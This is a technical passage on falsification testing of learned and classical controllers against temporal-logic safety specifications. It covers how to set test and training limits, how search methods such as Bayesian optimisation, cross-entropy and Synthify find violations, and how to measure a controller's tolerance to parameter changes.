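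Kapoor and colleagues do the opposite, training to a strict limit and also checking against a looser one. Their position limit of 0.1 m is 24 times stricter than the environment's 2.4 m, and they give no reason for choosing it. Because their controller maximises the formula containing this limit, 0.1 m is a target for the controller as well as a limit for judging it. They also report the standard return, which uses the 2.4 m limit, and the controller consistently earned the maximum of 200. *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also trains a cart-pole controller to tight limits, with the pole within 0.1 radians of vertical and the cart within 0.2 m of a target position.

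Neither paper by Zhang and colleagues gives numbers for its limits or reasons for choosing them. Both link to code that presumably contains the numbers, but the results are hard to interpret without them. In 2023, for instance, the team found no violations for two controllers of an engine's fuel supply and concluded that the system is always robust within the range of sensor errors they tested. A slightly stricter limit on the air-to-fuel ratio might have changed that result.

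For CarRun, training and testing also differ in the kind of limit. CarRun is one of the training tasks described in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022). The car incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or drives too fast, and training has to keep the average total cost per run below a limit. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use fails a run for a single unsafe step. One algorithm produced a CarRun controller whose average cost was 87 percent of the training limit, so it met the training constraint even though some of its steps were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues' controllers came from a different training method, so this figure does not describe them, but it shows that a test can be much stricter than training even if both use the same boundaries.

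A test can be looser than the training objective in how it treats time. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) trains mountain-car controllers to reach the hilltop in as few steps as possible, but verifies only that they reach it within a fixed number of steps. In cart-pole, it verifies only that the pole is upright at the end of the run, so a pole that leaned too far midway and then recovered would pass.

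These comparisons don't show how large the gap should be. Finding out would require training controllers to several limits and testing them all at the same one. The closest evidence comes from a baseline in Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's experiments, a cart-pole controller trained with a penalty for breaking the safety conditions. When they varied the masses, lengths and forces, it failed 179 times, about as often as the controller trained without the penalty. They attribute this to training without these variations. A penalty that starts exactly at the test limit evidently left this controller little room for error.

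### Choosing the limits

Setting a threshold should start with the level at which the system becomes dangerous, because that is the only number that does not depend on the controller. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks instead set a robot's speed limit at 50 percent of the maximum speed it reached after training. This is convenient for a benchmark because the same rule works for every robot, but the limit is not based on the speed at which the robot becomes dangerous.

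The 12-degree limit in cart-pole isn't a physical hazard either. In the simulator's equations, a steady push F can hold a motionless pole at an angle θ where

tan θ = F / (total mass × g)

With a force of 10 newtons, a mass of 1.1 kg and g = 9.8 m/s², this is about 43 degrees. If a worn battery reduces the force to 8 newtons, it is about 37 degrees. The usable angle is smaller on a short track or if the pole is already falling, but the controller can often recover a pole at 12 degrees. If leaning does no harm in itself, the tester could defend a test limit of 15 degrees.

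Gymnasium ends the run once the pole passes 12 degrees. If a run stops at 12.6 degrees, it has a margin of 2.4 degrees under the looser limit of 15 degrees, so a monitor would record a pass even though the pole was falling. To use the looser limit, the tester has to change the angle at which the simulator ends the run and simulate again. The controller then has to act at angles that did not occur in training, which is part of what the test should examine.

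Once the test limit is set, the engineer can choose the training limit by guessing how much room the controller needs, or by looking at how it fails. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, automate the second approach with a program called AutoSpec. When a controller succeeds too rarely, one of AutoSpec's steps collects the runs that became unsafe, takes the last few states of each, and removes the region they span from the permitted states. If several carts were moving outwards at high speed between 1.05 and 1.2 m just before they failed, training would forbid those positions at those speeds.

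Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the tightened specification also satisfies the original, so the original can still serve as the test. They tighten it to make the task easier to learn, not to allow for noise, but the result is the same, with a stricter limit in training than in testing.

The tester should write down the limits, the number of runs and the allowed failures before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester can always find a limit that the controller passes, which would be 1.31 m for the five runs above.

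### Extracting limits from runs

Sometimes nobody knows the right number to put in a formula, or the engineer wants to know what the controller can achieve. Parametric STL helps by replacing some of the numbers with unknowns. In □( |x| < c ), for example, c is unknown, and the task is to find the values of c for which every recorded run passes. For the five runs, any c above 1.3 works.

With two unknowns, the answer is a curve. If the car rule has an unknown deadline and an unknown speed limit, the braking run satisfies these combinations:

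| Deadline | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit must be above | 8 m/s | 6 m/s | 4 m/s | 3 m/s |

The curve shows how the engineer can trade the speed limit against the deadline. A car that must be below 5 m/s needs 2 seconds to slow down, while a car that gets only 1 second needs a speed limit above 6 m/s. The curve is fairly simple to calculate because raising the speed limit or the deadline can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse, so a program can find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval.

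Requirement mining combines this calculation with a search for failures. Suppose the tester has only the first four cart runs, whose highest peak is 1.15 m. The program sets a limit just above 1.15 m and searches for a run that breaks it. The search finds the run that peaks at 1.3 m, so the program raises the limit to just above 1.3 m and searches again. It stops when a search finds no violation, so the final limit will be too low if that search missed one.

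A mined limit describes the controller's behavior and doesn't establish what is safe. Using it to test the same controller would be circular, since the program sets it so that the controller passes. The limit is useful when compared with the hazard. Here the mined limit is at the stop, so the controller isn't safe. A mined limit can also serve as a baseline for checking whether retraining has made the peaks larger in a later version of the controller.

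Specification weakening means replacing a requirement that a system cannot meet with a looser one that it can. Zhang, who also led the tolerance papers, gives two ways to make a design robust in the thesis proposal *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* (2024): weakening the specification and adding a wrapper around the existing software. The proposal covers discrete systems such as voting machines and network protocols, not continuous signals, and lists weakening as future work. Its goal is to guarantee the desired property while keeping as much of the existing functionality as possible.

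The same priority makes sense for a controller. If a cart with a worn battery can't both stay within 1.0 m and return to the centre within 2 seconds, the engineer might extend the deadline to 4 seconds and keep the distance limit. Relaxing the distance limit is acceptable only if it still leaves room before the stop. In either case, the test report should include the original requirement and the conditions in which the controller failed it.

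### Does a looser limit hide failures?

Loosening the limit removes failures without making the controller any safer, as with the runs that peaked at 1.05 and 1.15 m. This is harmless for those runs because the stop is at 1.3 m, but it would be indefensible if the original limit already marked the hazard.

Ghosh and colleagues tested such a case with a simulated car that starts at 3 m/s and has to stop before an obstacle 5 m ahead. The sensor reading of the obstacle's position can be off by up to half a metre. The controller is a simple hand-designed rule, not a learned one. The robustness value is the smallest distance to the obstacle, so zero means contact. They ran a guided search over the full set of sensor readings ten times, and the worst failure in each run averaged only 1.4 cm past the obstacle. A tester who loosened the limit by 5 cm to allow for noise would almost certainly have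 seen no failures, even though the car hits the obstacle. The buffer has to go into the controller's design instead, so that the car stops 5 cm early.

A strict limit can mislead as well. For example, two cart controllers might each be run 100 times with the stop still at 1.3 m. Controller A peaks between 1.05 and 1.15 m in every run and exceeds 1.1 m in half of them. Controller B stays below 0.6 m in 98 runs and hits the stop in the other two.

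| Test limit | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | 1.1 m | 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of A | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Failures of B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A looks far worse than B at 1.0 m but better at 1.2 m, and only B has ever hit the stop. Someone who saw just one column could pick the wrong controller. The full table also shows that A depends on a narrow buffer, so a small change in friction could push many of its runs past 1.2 m.

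Reporting failures across a range of limits therefore answers most of the objection. This adds almost no work if the simulator keeps running past the loosest limit, because the monitor can apply every limit to the same recordings. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) reports proofs this way, checking cart-pole controllers against one formula with several angle limits, always with the cart within 1 m of the centre, and marking each result as true, false or unknown. One controller provably keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, while another satisfies none of the limits.

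To show the effect of a stricter limit, a test should change the limit and keep the conditions the same. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* tests controllers that have to hold a speed close to a target, within 5 percent over the last 10 seconds in the easiest of four scenarios. An ordinary PPO controller met the requirement comfortably in that scenario but in only 60 percent of runs in the hardest. The specification became tighter across the scenarios as the disturbances grew, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the stricter limit. Rechecking the runs from the hardest scenario against the original 5 percent limit would separate the two effects.

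## Searching for a run that violates the specification

A tester who has written the formula and chosen its limits still needs conditions that break it. Falsification treats the search for them as a minimisation problem:

find the w in W with the lowest ρ( φ, run(w) )

Here w is one set of conditions, W is the permitted range, run(w) is the simulator's run under those conditions, and ρ is the robustness value of the formula φ. The search can stop before reaching the minimum, because any run with a robustness value below zero is a counterexample.

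The conditions can include the starting state, physical parameters such as friction, and inputs that change during the run, such as wind. The tester has to describe the curve of each changing input with a few numbers. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The inputs are defined by seven throttle settings and three brake settings, evenly spaced over 50 seconds with interpolation in between, so the search is over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points is a counterexample, with a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness value of about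 −0.2.

The spacing between settings limits what the search can find. If the brake is set only at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, the search cannot try a short press of the brake at 10 seconds.

### Random sampling as the baseline

The simplest way to search is to draw conditions at random. If a fraction p of the conditions leads to failure, N random runs include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Lin and colleagues measured 226 failures in 100,000 cart-pole tests. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 36 percent in 200 random runs and 90 percent in 1,000.

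Random sampling makes no assumptions about the simulator, has nothing to tune, and can run on many computers at once. A guided search gives up some of these advantages to learn from earlier runs, so it is worth using only if it finds failures in fewer simulations. In the cart-pole experiment by Lin and colleagues, the reward-guided tools did not find failures in fewer simulations than random sampling.

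### A statistical model for each predicate

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the simulations so far and uses it to choose the next one. Ghosh and colleagues adapt it to logical formulas:

1. Split the formula into a tree, with the predicates at the ends of the branches. Each "and" becomes a minimum and each "or" a maximum.
2. Simulate a few conditions and fit a separate model to each predicate.
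3. For any untested condition, compute a pessimistic estimate of each predicate.
4. Combine the estimates through the tree's minimums and maximums.
5. Simulate the condition with the lowest combined estimate.
6. Add the measured value of each predicate to its model, and return to step 3.

The models are Gaussian processes, which predict a value m for every untested condition, along with a standard deviation s that is small near tested conditions and grows with distance from them. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the influence of a test fades. Suppose the only test so far used a 0.1 kg pole and gave a margin of 0.75. With a typical kernel that fades over about 0.2 kg, the model predicts a margin of 0.46 for a 0.3 kg pole, with a standard deviation of 0.80. For a 0.5 kg pole, it predicts 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.99.

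The pessimistic estimate, or lower confidence bound, is m − √β·s, where β sets the degree of caution. With √β = 2, the bounds are −1.14 for the 0.3 kg pole and −1.88 for the 0.5 kg pole, so the search would try the heavier pole. The bound can be low because the predicted value m is low or because the uncertainty s is high, so the search balances revisiting bad regions against exploring new ones.

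Step 4 is easiest to see in the mountain-car test. Ghosh and colleagues count a run as safe if the car reaches the goal quickly, or if it stays near its starting point and keeps its speed within bounds. The value is max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃)), where μ₁ is the margin on time, μ₂ on distance and μ₃ on speed. These are invented lower bounds for three untested conditions:

| Condition | Time | Distance | Speed | Combined |
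|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

The search simulates condition B. Condition C has the lowest single bound, but even under the pessimistic estimate the car reaches the goal there in time, which is enough to satisfy the formula. Suppose the simulation of B gives margins of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The run passes with a value of 0.4, all three models' predictions become more certain around B, and the next round probably simulates a different condition.

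Finding the lowest combined bound is itself a minimisation, but it uses only the fitted models and so needs no simulations.

### Why one model of the whole formula fails

The robustness value combines predicates through minima and maxima, so it has a kink wherever the predicate that determines the value changes. Fitting a single Gaussian process to it would be simpler, but the usual kernels assume a smooth function.

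Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy problem, minimising max(sin w, cos w) + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. The minimum, about −0.06, is where the two curves cross near w = 3.93, and only 1.6 percent of the range gives a negative value. They ran each search 15 times, starting from five random samples and continuing for 50 iterations. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, every run settled on the minimum after about 5 iterations. With a single model, the search took over 35 iterations, and 5 of the 15 runs never reached the minimum. One run they plot settled on a point with a positive value, so a tester would have seen no failure. Fifty-five random samples would hit the negative region 58 percent of the time, so the single model was not much better than random sampling.

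Ghosh and colleagues also tested learned controllers, giving each method 200 simulations and repeating the experiment ten times. In Reacher, the robot-arm task in which random testing sometimes found nothing, they varied six parameters covering the target's position and disturbances to the arm's position and velocity. Separate models again consistently found more failures than a single model or random sampling. The worst failure averaged −0.1283 with separate models and −0.1212 with a single model, with standard deviations across repetitions of 0.0006 and 0.0042 respectively.

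In mountain car, the single model found fewer failures than random sampling in a controller trained with PPO, and about as many in a controller trained with DDPG. Separate models found far more failures than either method in both controllers. These counts favor any search that keeps returning to one bad region, because a hundred nearly identical failures raise the total more than ten different ones.

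Separate models don't remove every kink. Ghosh and colleagues' formulas contain no temporal operators, so "always" has to be expressed inside a predicate, for example as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run. That minimum can also have kinks where the time of closest approach jumps from one moment to another.

### What the certificate requires

If the lowest combined bound rises above zero, the search has no suspicious conditions left. Ghosh and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the circumstances in which this proves something. The degree of caution has to be at least

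√β = B₁ + … + B_q + 4σ √( 1 + ln(1/δ) + I )

for q predicates, where B₁ to B_q limit how rough each predicate may be, σ is the size of the measurement noise, δ is the accepted risk of error, and I is the total information that the measurements so far have given about the predicates. If the lowest combined bound is then above zero, every condition in the range satisfies the formula, with probability at least 1 − δ.

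The theorem has two main assumptions. Each predicate must be a function that the kernel can build, with a norm (a measure of its size and roughness) no larger than that predicate's B. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

With probability 1 − δ, every predicate is above its lower bound at every condition. Raising an input to a minimum or maximum never lowers the output, so the formula's true value is also above the combined bound at every condition. If the lowest point of the combined bound is positive, the true value is positive at every condition.

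With two predicates, B = 1 for each, σ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and I = 20, √β is about 2.2. If each B were 5, √β would be 10.2, and the predictions would have to be more than ten standard deviations above zero. Nobody knows the right B for a black-box simulator, and a guess that is too low invalidates the certificate.

A further theorem shows that, after enough simulations, the worst value found is within ε of the true worst with high probability, but halving ε takes at least four times as many simulations. All the experiments in the paper ended in counterexamples, so none used the certificate.

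### Cross-entropy, evolution and annealing

The cross-entropy method maintains a probability distribution over conditions. It might draw 100 conditions, simulate them, keep the ten with the lowest robustness values, and refit the distribution to those ten. If the first batch of pole masses averages 0.3 kg and the ten worst average 0.45 kg, the next batch will centre on 0.45 kg. After a few rounds, most draws are close to a failure, though a distribution with a single peak can settle on one kind of failure and miss the rest.

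Corso and colleagues class this as importance sampling, because the draws can also be used to estimate how often failures occur. Each failure gets a weight of p/q, where p is the probability of its conditions in the real world and q is their probability in the search. A failure whose conditions are 20 times as likely in the search as in the real world therefore counts as a twentieth of a failure.

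Evolutionary search keeps a population of conditions, combines those with low values, and randomly changes the results. A popular variant, CMA-ES, instead adapts the centre and shape of a normal distribution, much as the cross-entropy method does. According to Corso and colleagues, evolutionary algorithms are not guaranteed to converge but can work well on very large input spaces.

Simulated annealing changes one set of conditions a little at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the robustness value, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. When T is 0.1, a step from 0.2 to 0.3 has a 37 percent chance of being accepted. Such steps let the search leave a shallow local minimum, and they become rarer as T falls.

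### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

The methods described so far choose the whole input before a run starts. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) instead train a second controller to cause a violation by choosing each input from the current state of the system under test. Its reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the margin at that moment. Whether an "always" requirement holds depends on the lowest margin in the run, but the controller is trained to maximize a sum of rewards, so the exponential gives low margins more weight in that sum. For example, margins of 2, 1 and −1 give rewards of −0.86, −0.63 and 1.72, so the one violation outweighs the two steps that satisfy the requirement.

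Akazaki and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, on the automatic-transmission car with nine formulas. Each method got 20 searches per formula, with up to 200 runs per search. The table shows the percentage of searches that found a violation for three of the formulas.

| Requirement | A3C | DDQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below a limit | 100 | 100 | 65 | 10 |
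| Road speed stays below a limit | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After shifting into first gear, the car stays in it for a second | 75 | 10 | 20 | 85 |

Learned searchers needed significantly fewer runs on five formulas. Cross-entropy needed significantly fewer on one, the gear rule in the last row. Akazaki and colleagues think cross-entropy did better there because all the variables in that rule are discrete. A gear is either engaged or not, so the reward doesn't show when a violation is close. They also report each method at its best time step, so a tester who hasn't tuned the time step should expect worse results from all four methods.

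The results were more even when Chang and colleagues trained a car to cause accidents among others that use adaptive cruise control. Out of 1,000 samples on a single lane, cross-entropy found 528 counterexamples on average and the learned attacker found 104. On a motorway with several lanes, the learned attacker found more, 155 against 118, but each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore finds about 3.2 counterexamples per minute there and the learned attacker about 1.3, so the learned attacker is better only if the number of simulations matters more than time.

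### How existing tools did on learned controllers

The transmission and cruise-control systems use conventional control software. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for nine industrial systems and tested them with four algorithms. They used Nelder–Mead (which moves a small cluster of test points downhill) and CMA-ES from the tool Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR (a two-level form of Bayesian optimisation) from the tool S-TaLiRo. Each algorithm made 30 attempts per controller, with up to 300 simulations in each. The table shows how many attempts found a violation for some of the controllers.

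| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (SAC) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Engine fuel, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, learned (PPO) | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Engine fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Wind turbine, conventional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Every algorithm had at least one controller for which it never found a violation but another algorithm did. For the learned fuel controller, Nelder–Mead found a violation after about 7 simulations on average, while annealing and SOAR failed in all 30 attempts.

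The evidence mainly supports the conclusion that no single algorithm is enough. It gives less support to Song and colleagues' conclusion that existing tools fall short on learned controllers, because the conventional controllers in the last two rows show the same gaps. For 12 of the 23 learned controllers, none of the four algorithms found a violation. Some of these controllers may be safe, but the experiment can't distinguish them from controllers whose failures all four algorithms missed.

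### Proxy programs and newer tools

Later tools take advantage of the controller being a neural network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifAI, which has two nested loops. The outer loop uses coverage measures to choose inputs that exercise new behaviour, and the inner loop searches near promising inputs for lower robustness values.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, replace the network with a cheap imitation during the search. In one of their systems, a simulated self-driving car, running the network took 79 percent of the search time. Their tool, Synthify, fits a linear formula to the network's behaviour, such as

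steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272

and runs simulated annealing with this proxy in control. When the proxy breaks the specification, Synthify repeats the run with the real controller. If the real controller passes, Synthify adjusts the proxy to match it more closely.

Synthify also splits a conjunction into its parts and tries to violate one part at a time. Nine times in ten it picks a part at random, and otherwise it picks the part with the lowest value so far. This prevents the search from violating the easiest part again and again.

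Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, a Python version of S-TaLiRo, on eight systems with learned controllers:

| Average over the systems | Synthify | PSY-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that found a violation | 100% | 54.5% |
| Violations found in 10 minutes | 330 | 42 |
| Parts of the specification broken | 83.9% | 35.3% |

In cart-pole, both tools succeeded in nearly every trial, but in 10 minutes Synthify found 561 violations and the other tool found 100. Synthify broke almost all the limits, while the other tool broke half. Removing the proxy from Synthify cut its overall success rate to 51.7 percent. Removing the sampling of parts left the success rate at 100 percent but cut the share of parts broken to 46 percent. The proxy therefore helps Synthify find a violation at all, and the sampling helps it break more parts of the specification.

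The comparison leaves out seven systems whose controllers had never failed in earlier work, so it doesn't show how well Synthify works when failures are very rare. It also doesn't include random sampling. Shi and colleagues warn that a linear proxy is unlikely to work for controllers that take images as input.

The newest search method uses a large language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the model the signal names, the results of earlier runs, and the moment at which each run came closest to failing, and it proposes one new input at a time. On a public benchmark, their tool needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 specifications, and for six of them it usually found a violation in the first simulation. A language model can use the names "throttle" and "speed" to propose full throttle as a first attempt at breaking a speed limit, whereas a numerical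 optimiser has no information before its first run. This advantage should shrink when a failure depends on a quirk of the trained network that the signal names don't reveal. Because the benchmark is public, it may also have been in the language model's training data.

### Choosing a method

Simulation time matters most when choosing a search method. If one simulation takes ten minutes, 200 take 33 hours, so it makes sense to use some computing time to choose each one well, as Bayesian optimisation does. If one takes 10 milliseconds, a million random runs take under three hours and will almost certainly hit any failure region that fills one part in 100,000 of the range. A proxy program helps only if the controller is the slow part. Once Synthify had built its proxy, simulating the physical system took 66 percent of the remaining time.

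The choice of search method also depends on the number of parameters. Gaussian processes cope poorly with many parameters and many samples, according to Corso and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues, however, got good results with them on the braking car, using its 100 sensor readings as parameters, and compressing these into fewer inputs made the search worse. That test was simple, with a linear controller and a single predicate in the specification. With dozens of parameters, CMA-ES or cross-entropy is a safer first choice. If the parameters are inputs at successive moments of a long run, and the simulator exposes its state, a learned searcher may do better because it doesn't have to choose the whole sequence at once.

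The formula can rule out some options:

- Several predicates joined by "and" and "or" call for a separate model of each.
- A conjunction with one easy part calls for attacking the parts separately.
- An implication may need a search that first triggers the condition, as in the ship example.
- Gears, flags and other discrete signals give guided methods little to follow, so random sampling or cross-entropy is a sensible start.

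Some testers want a map of where the controller is safe, nearly unsafe and unsafe. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, also fit a Gaussian process, but they choose each test where the model is uncertain or has predicted nearby results badly. When a robot arm had to reach a cube on a table, this gave a more accurate map than random or evenly spaced tests for most numbers of tests. With only 10 to 30 tests beyond the initial 50, it was no better than even spacing.

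### Recognising a failed search

If a search finds no counterexample, the controller may be safe, or the search may not have worked. The tester can check the search's records for signs that it didn't work.

The easiest warning sign to spot is hundreds of different conditions giving exactly the same robustness value. The search then has nothing to guide it toward a violation, and running more simulations won't fix this. The tester has to change how robustness is calculated, for example by rescaling the predicates or replacing a true-or-false signal with a distance.

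Results that change with the random seed are another sign. In Song and colleagues' experiment, Nelder–Mead found a violation in the SAC cruise controller in only 1 of 30 attempts, so a single attempt would have had a 97 percent chance of finding nothing. It is reasonable to repeat the search at least ten times with different seeds and compare the lowest value from each. If these values differ widely, most of the searches stopped short of the minimum. Close agreement is more reassuring, although all ten searches could be stuck in the same local minimum.

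Finally, the tester should compare the guided search with random sampling to check that the guidance helps. Both methods should get the same total number of simulations, counting the guided search's initial samples and any runs used to train a searcher. The fairest measure is the number of simulations before the first failure, over many repetitions. If neither method finds a failure, the tester can compare the lowest values they reached.

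It also helps to test the search on a controller with a planted fault, such as a 0.1-second reaction delay, after confirming by hand that the fault causes a violation under some condition in the search range. If the search can't find a violation in that controller, finding none in the real one is little evidence that the real one meets the specification.

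## Measuring how much change a controller tolerates

A search over a wide enough range of conditions usually finds a failure. Zhang and colleagues (2023) show a cart-pole controller that balances the pole with a push of 10 newtons and drops it with a push of 20. An engineer whose motor delivers between 9 and 11 newtons learns little from this. The engineer would learn more from knowing how far conditions can differ from those in training before the controller violates its specification.

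### Tolerance as a set of settings

This is what Zhang and colleagues call tolerance in their 2024 study. To write it as a formula, let δ stand for one setting of the simulator's adjustable parameters, δ₀ for the nominal setting, and Γ(δ) for the lowest robustness value among all runs that the controller can produce under δ. Then

tolerance = the set of all δ with Γ(δ) ≥ 0

Under this strict reading, a controller that drops a 0.2 kg pole from even one starting position in a million does not tolerate a 0.2 kg pole. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work any version that allows a small probability of failure.

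The set of changes a controller tolerates can have any shape. Suppose a cart-pole controller passes with every push from 7 to 14 newtons, except in a narrow band between 11.2 and 11.4 where it overcorrects. The tolerated set then consists of two separate ranges. The controller is safe at 13 newtons, but if the motor's push drifts from 10 to 13, it crosses the band where the controller fails.

Nobody can compute this set exactly for a black-box controller, since that would require checking every run at every setting. Zhang and colleagues instead try to falsify a proposed range of settings by searching it for a δ with Γ(δ) < 0.

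### Why the nearest violation matters most

Among all the violations in the range, they look for the one with the smallest distance from the nominal setting:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0

Engineers should deal with small changes first, because they are more likely in practice than large ones and retraining is expensive. The distance d to the nearest violation also describes a whole region, since the controller tolerates every setting in the range that is closer than d.

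The obvious way to find it is to add the distance to the robustness value and give the sum to an existing falsification tool. These invented numbers show why that works poorly:

| Setting | Distance | Lowest robustness value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Small change, barely fails | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| Large change, fails badly | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

The second row is the right answer, but it has the worst sum, and even the nominal setting, which isn't a violation, scores better. Changing the weight on the distance doesn't help, because the second row beats the nominal setting only if the weight is below 0.55 and beats the third row only if it is above 1.97.

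### Searching in two layers

Zhang and colleagues split the search in two. An outer search chooses the parameters, and an inner search looks for the worst run under each choice:

1. Draw a batch of settings from the range.
2. Configure the simulator for each setting.
3. Search the starting states or inputs for the run with the lowest robustness value.
4. Score the setting, using that value and its distance from the nominal setting.
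5. Update the best violation so far, and use the scores to choose the next batch.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose the outer search tries pushes of 13 and 16 newtons, and the inner search runs the controller from 100 starting states at each. The lowest value is 0.12 at 13 newtons and −0.08 at 16, so the next batch concentrates on pushes between them. If the lowest value at 14.5 newtons is −0.01, that push replaces 16 newtons as the nearest violation.

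The inner search keeps looking for the lowest value after it finds a violation, where ordinary falsification would stop, because the outer search depends on how badly each setting fails. Either layer can use any standard method. Zhang and colleagues mostly use CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm from the previous section, for both.

A weak inner search makes a controller look more tolerant than it is. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests, including random pushes and a single short impact, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A second controller, trained to choose the pushes, made the robot fall every time. A tester who used random pushes as the inner search would have recorded that the robot's controller tolerates 100 newtons.

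### Comparing the worst runs

Sometimes the robustness value barely differs between two settings, which gives the outer search little to follow. Zhang and colleagues add a second clue, the similarity between the worst run under a setting and the worst run under nominal conditions. They treat each run as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity

(run · nominal run) / ( ‖run‖ × ‖nominal run‖ )

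which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and lower if they differ in shape. They reason that a controller overfits to the system it trained on, so a worst run that looks unfamiliar suggests that a violation is near. The search adds the similarity to the robustness value and looks for a low total.

In their CarRun example, the car must stay between two boundaries. Its nominal multipliers are 20.0 for steering and 0.5 for speed.

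| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering multiplier | 16.566 | 15.136 |
| Speed multiplier | 0.409 | 0.447 |
| Normalised distance | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| Lowest robustness value | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Similarity to the nominal worst run | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Value plus similarity | 1.030 | 1.120 |

Neither setting causes a violation. B looks very slightly more promising on robustness value alone, but A is clearly ahead once similarity is included, so the search continues in A's direction. The example doesn't confirm that there is a violation in that direction.

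The measure uses cosine similarity, so it cannot detect a difference in scale alone. For example, a car with sideways positions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m has a similarity of 1 with a car at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, although the second car is always twice as far from the centre.

### Results on six systems

Zhang and colleagues tested learned controllers for six systems, running each search three times with 10,000 simulations per run. In each run, the two-layer searches tried 100 settings with 100 simulations each. The table gives the distance of the nearest violation, followed in brackets by the total number of violations in the three runs.

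| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
| Lunar Lander | None found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
| CarCircle (a car on a circular path) | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| CarRun | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not possible | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

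The one-layer tool could not represent the parameters for cruise control. On the other five systems, the plain two-layer search always found a nearer violation. On Lunar Lander, the one-layer search found no violations in 30,000 simulations, although about a quarter of the settings that the two-layer search tried led to violations. Violations were evidently not rare, so the combined objective probably kept the one-layer search close to the nominal setting, as in the invented example.

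Elsewhere the gains vary. A drop from 0.143 to 0.102 is substantial, but 0.299 and 0.296 are nearly the same, and three runs are too few to rule out luck. Some of the difference may also come from the algorithm rather than the number of layers, because on the four systems that run in Python, the one-layer tool used a form of simulated annealing instead of CMA-ES.

Adding the similarity brought the nearest violation closer on four systems and moved it further away on cruise control and the water tank. On cruise control, the search found more than twice as many violations with the similarity, but the nearest was at 0.138 instead of 0.110. The average distance of the violations rose on four of the six systems, which makes sense because rewarding unfamiliar runs pulls the search away from nominal conditions. A tester who has the resources should run the search both with and without the similarity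 and keep the nearest violation from either.

### Classical and learned controllers

Because the definition treats the controller as a black box, it also works for controllers that engineers design by hand. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a classical and a learned controller on the same system, with the same formula and range. They varied two parameters and tried 100 settings per run, in three runs with random sampling and three with CMA-ES. The second column of the table shows the share of the 300 random settings that led to a violation, which estimates how much of the range is unsafe. The third shows the nearest violation found across all six runs.

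| System and controller | Unsafe share | Nearest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, classical | 9% | 0.38 |
| Cart-pole, learned | 22% | 0.26 |
| Lunar Lander, classical | 24% | 0.03 |
| Lunar Lander, learned | 33% | 0.03 |
| Cruise control, classical | 0.3% | 0.64 |
| Cruise control, learned | 18% | 0.11 |
| Water tank, classical | 36% | 0.06 |
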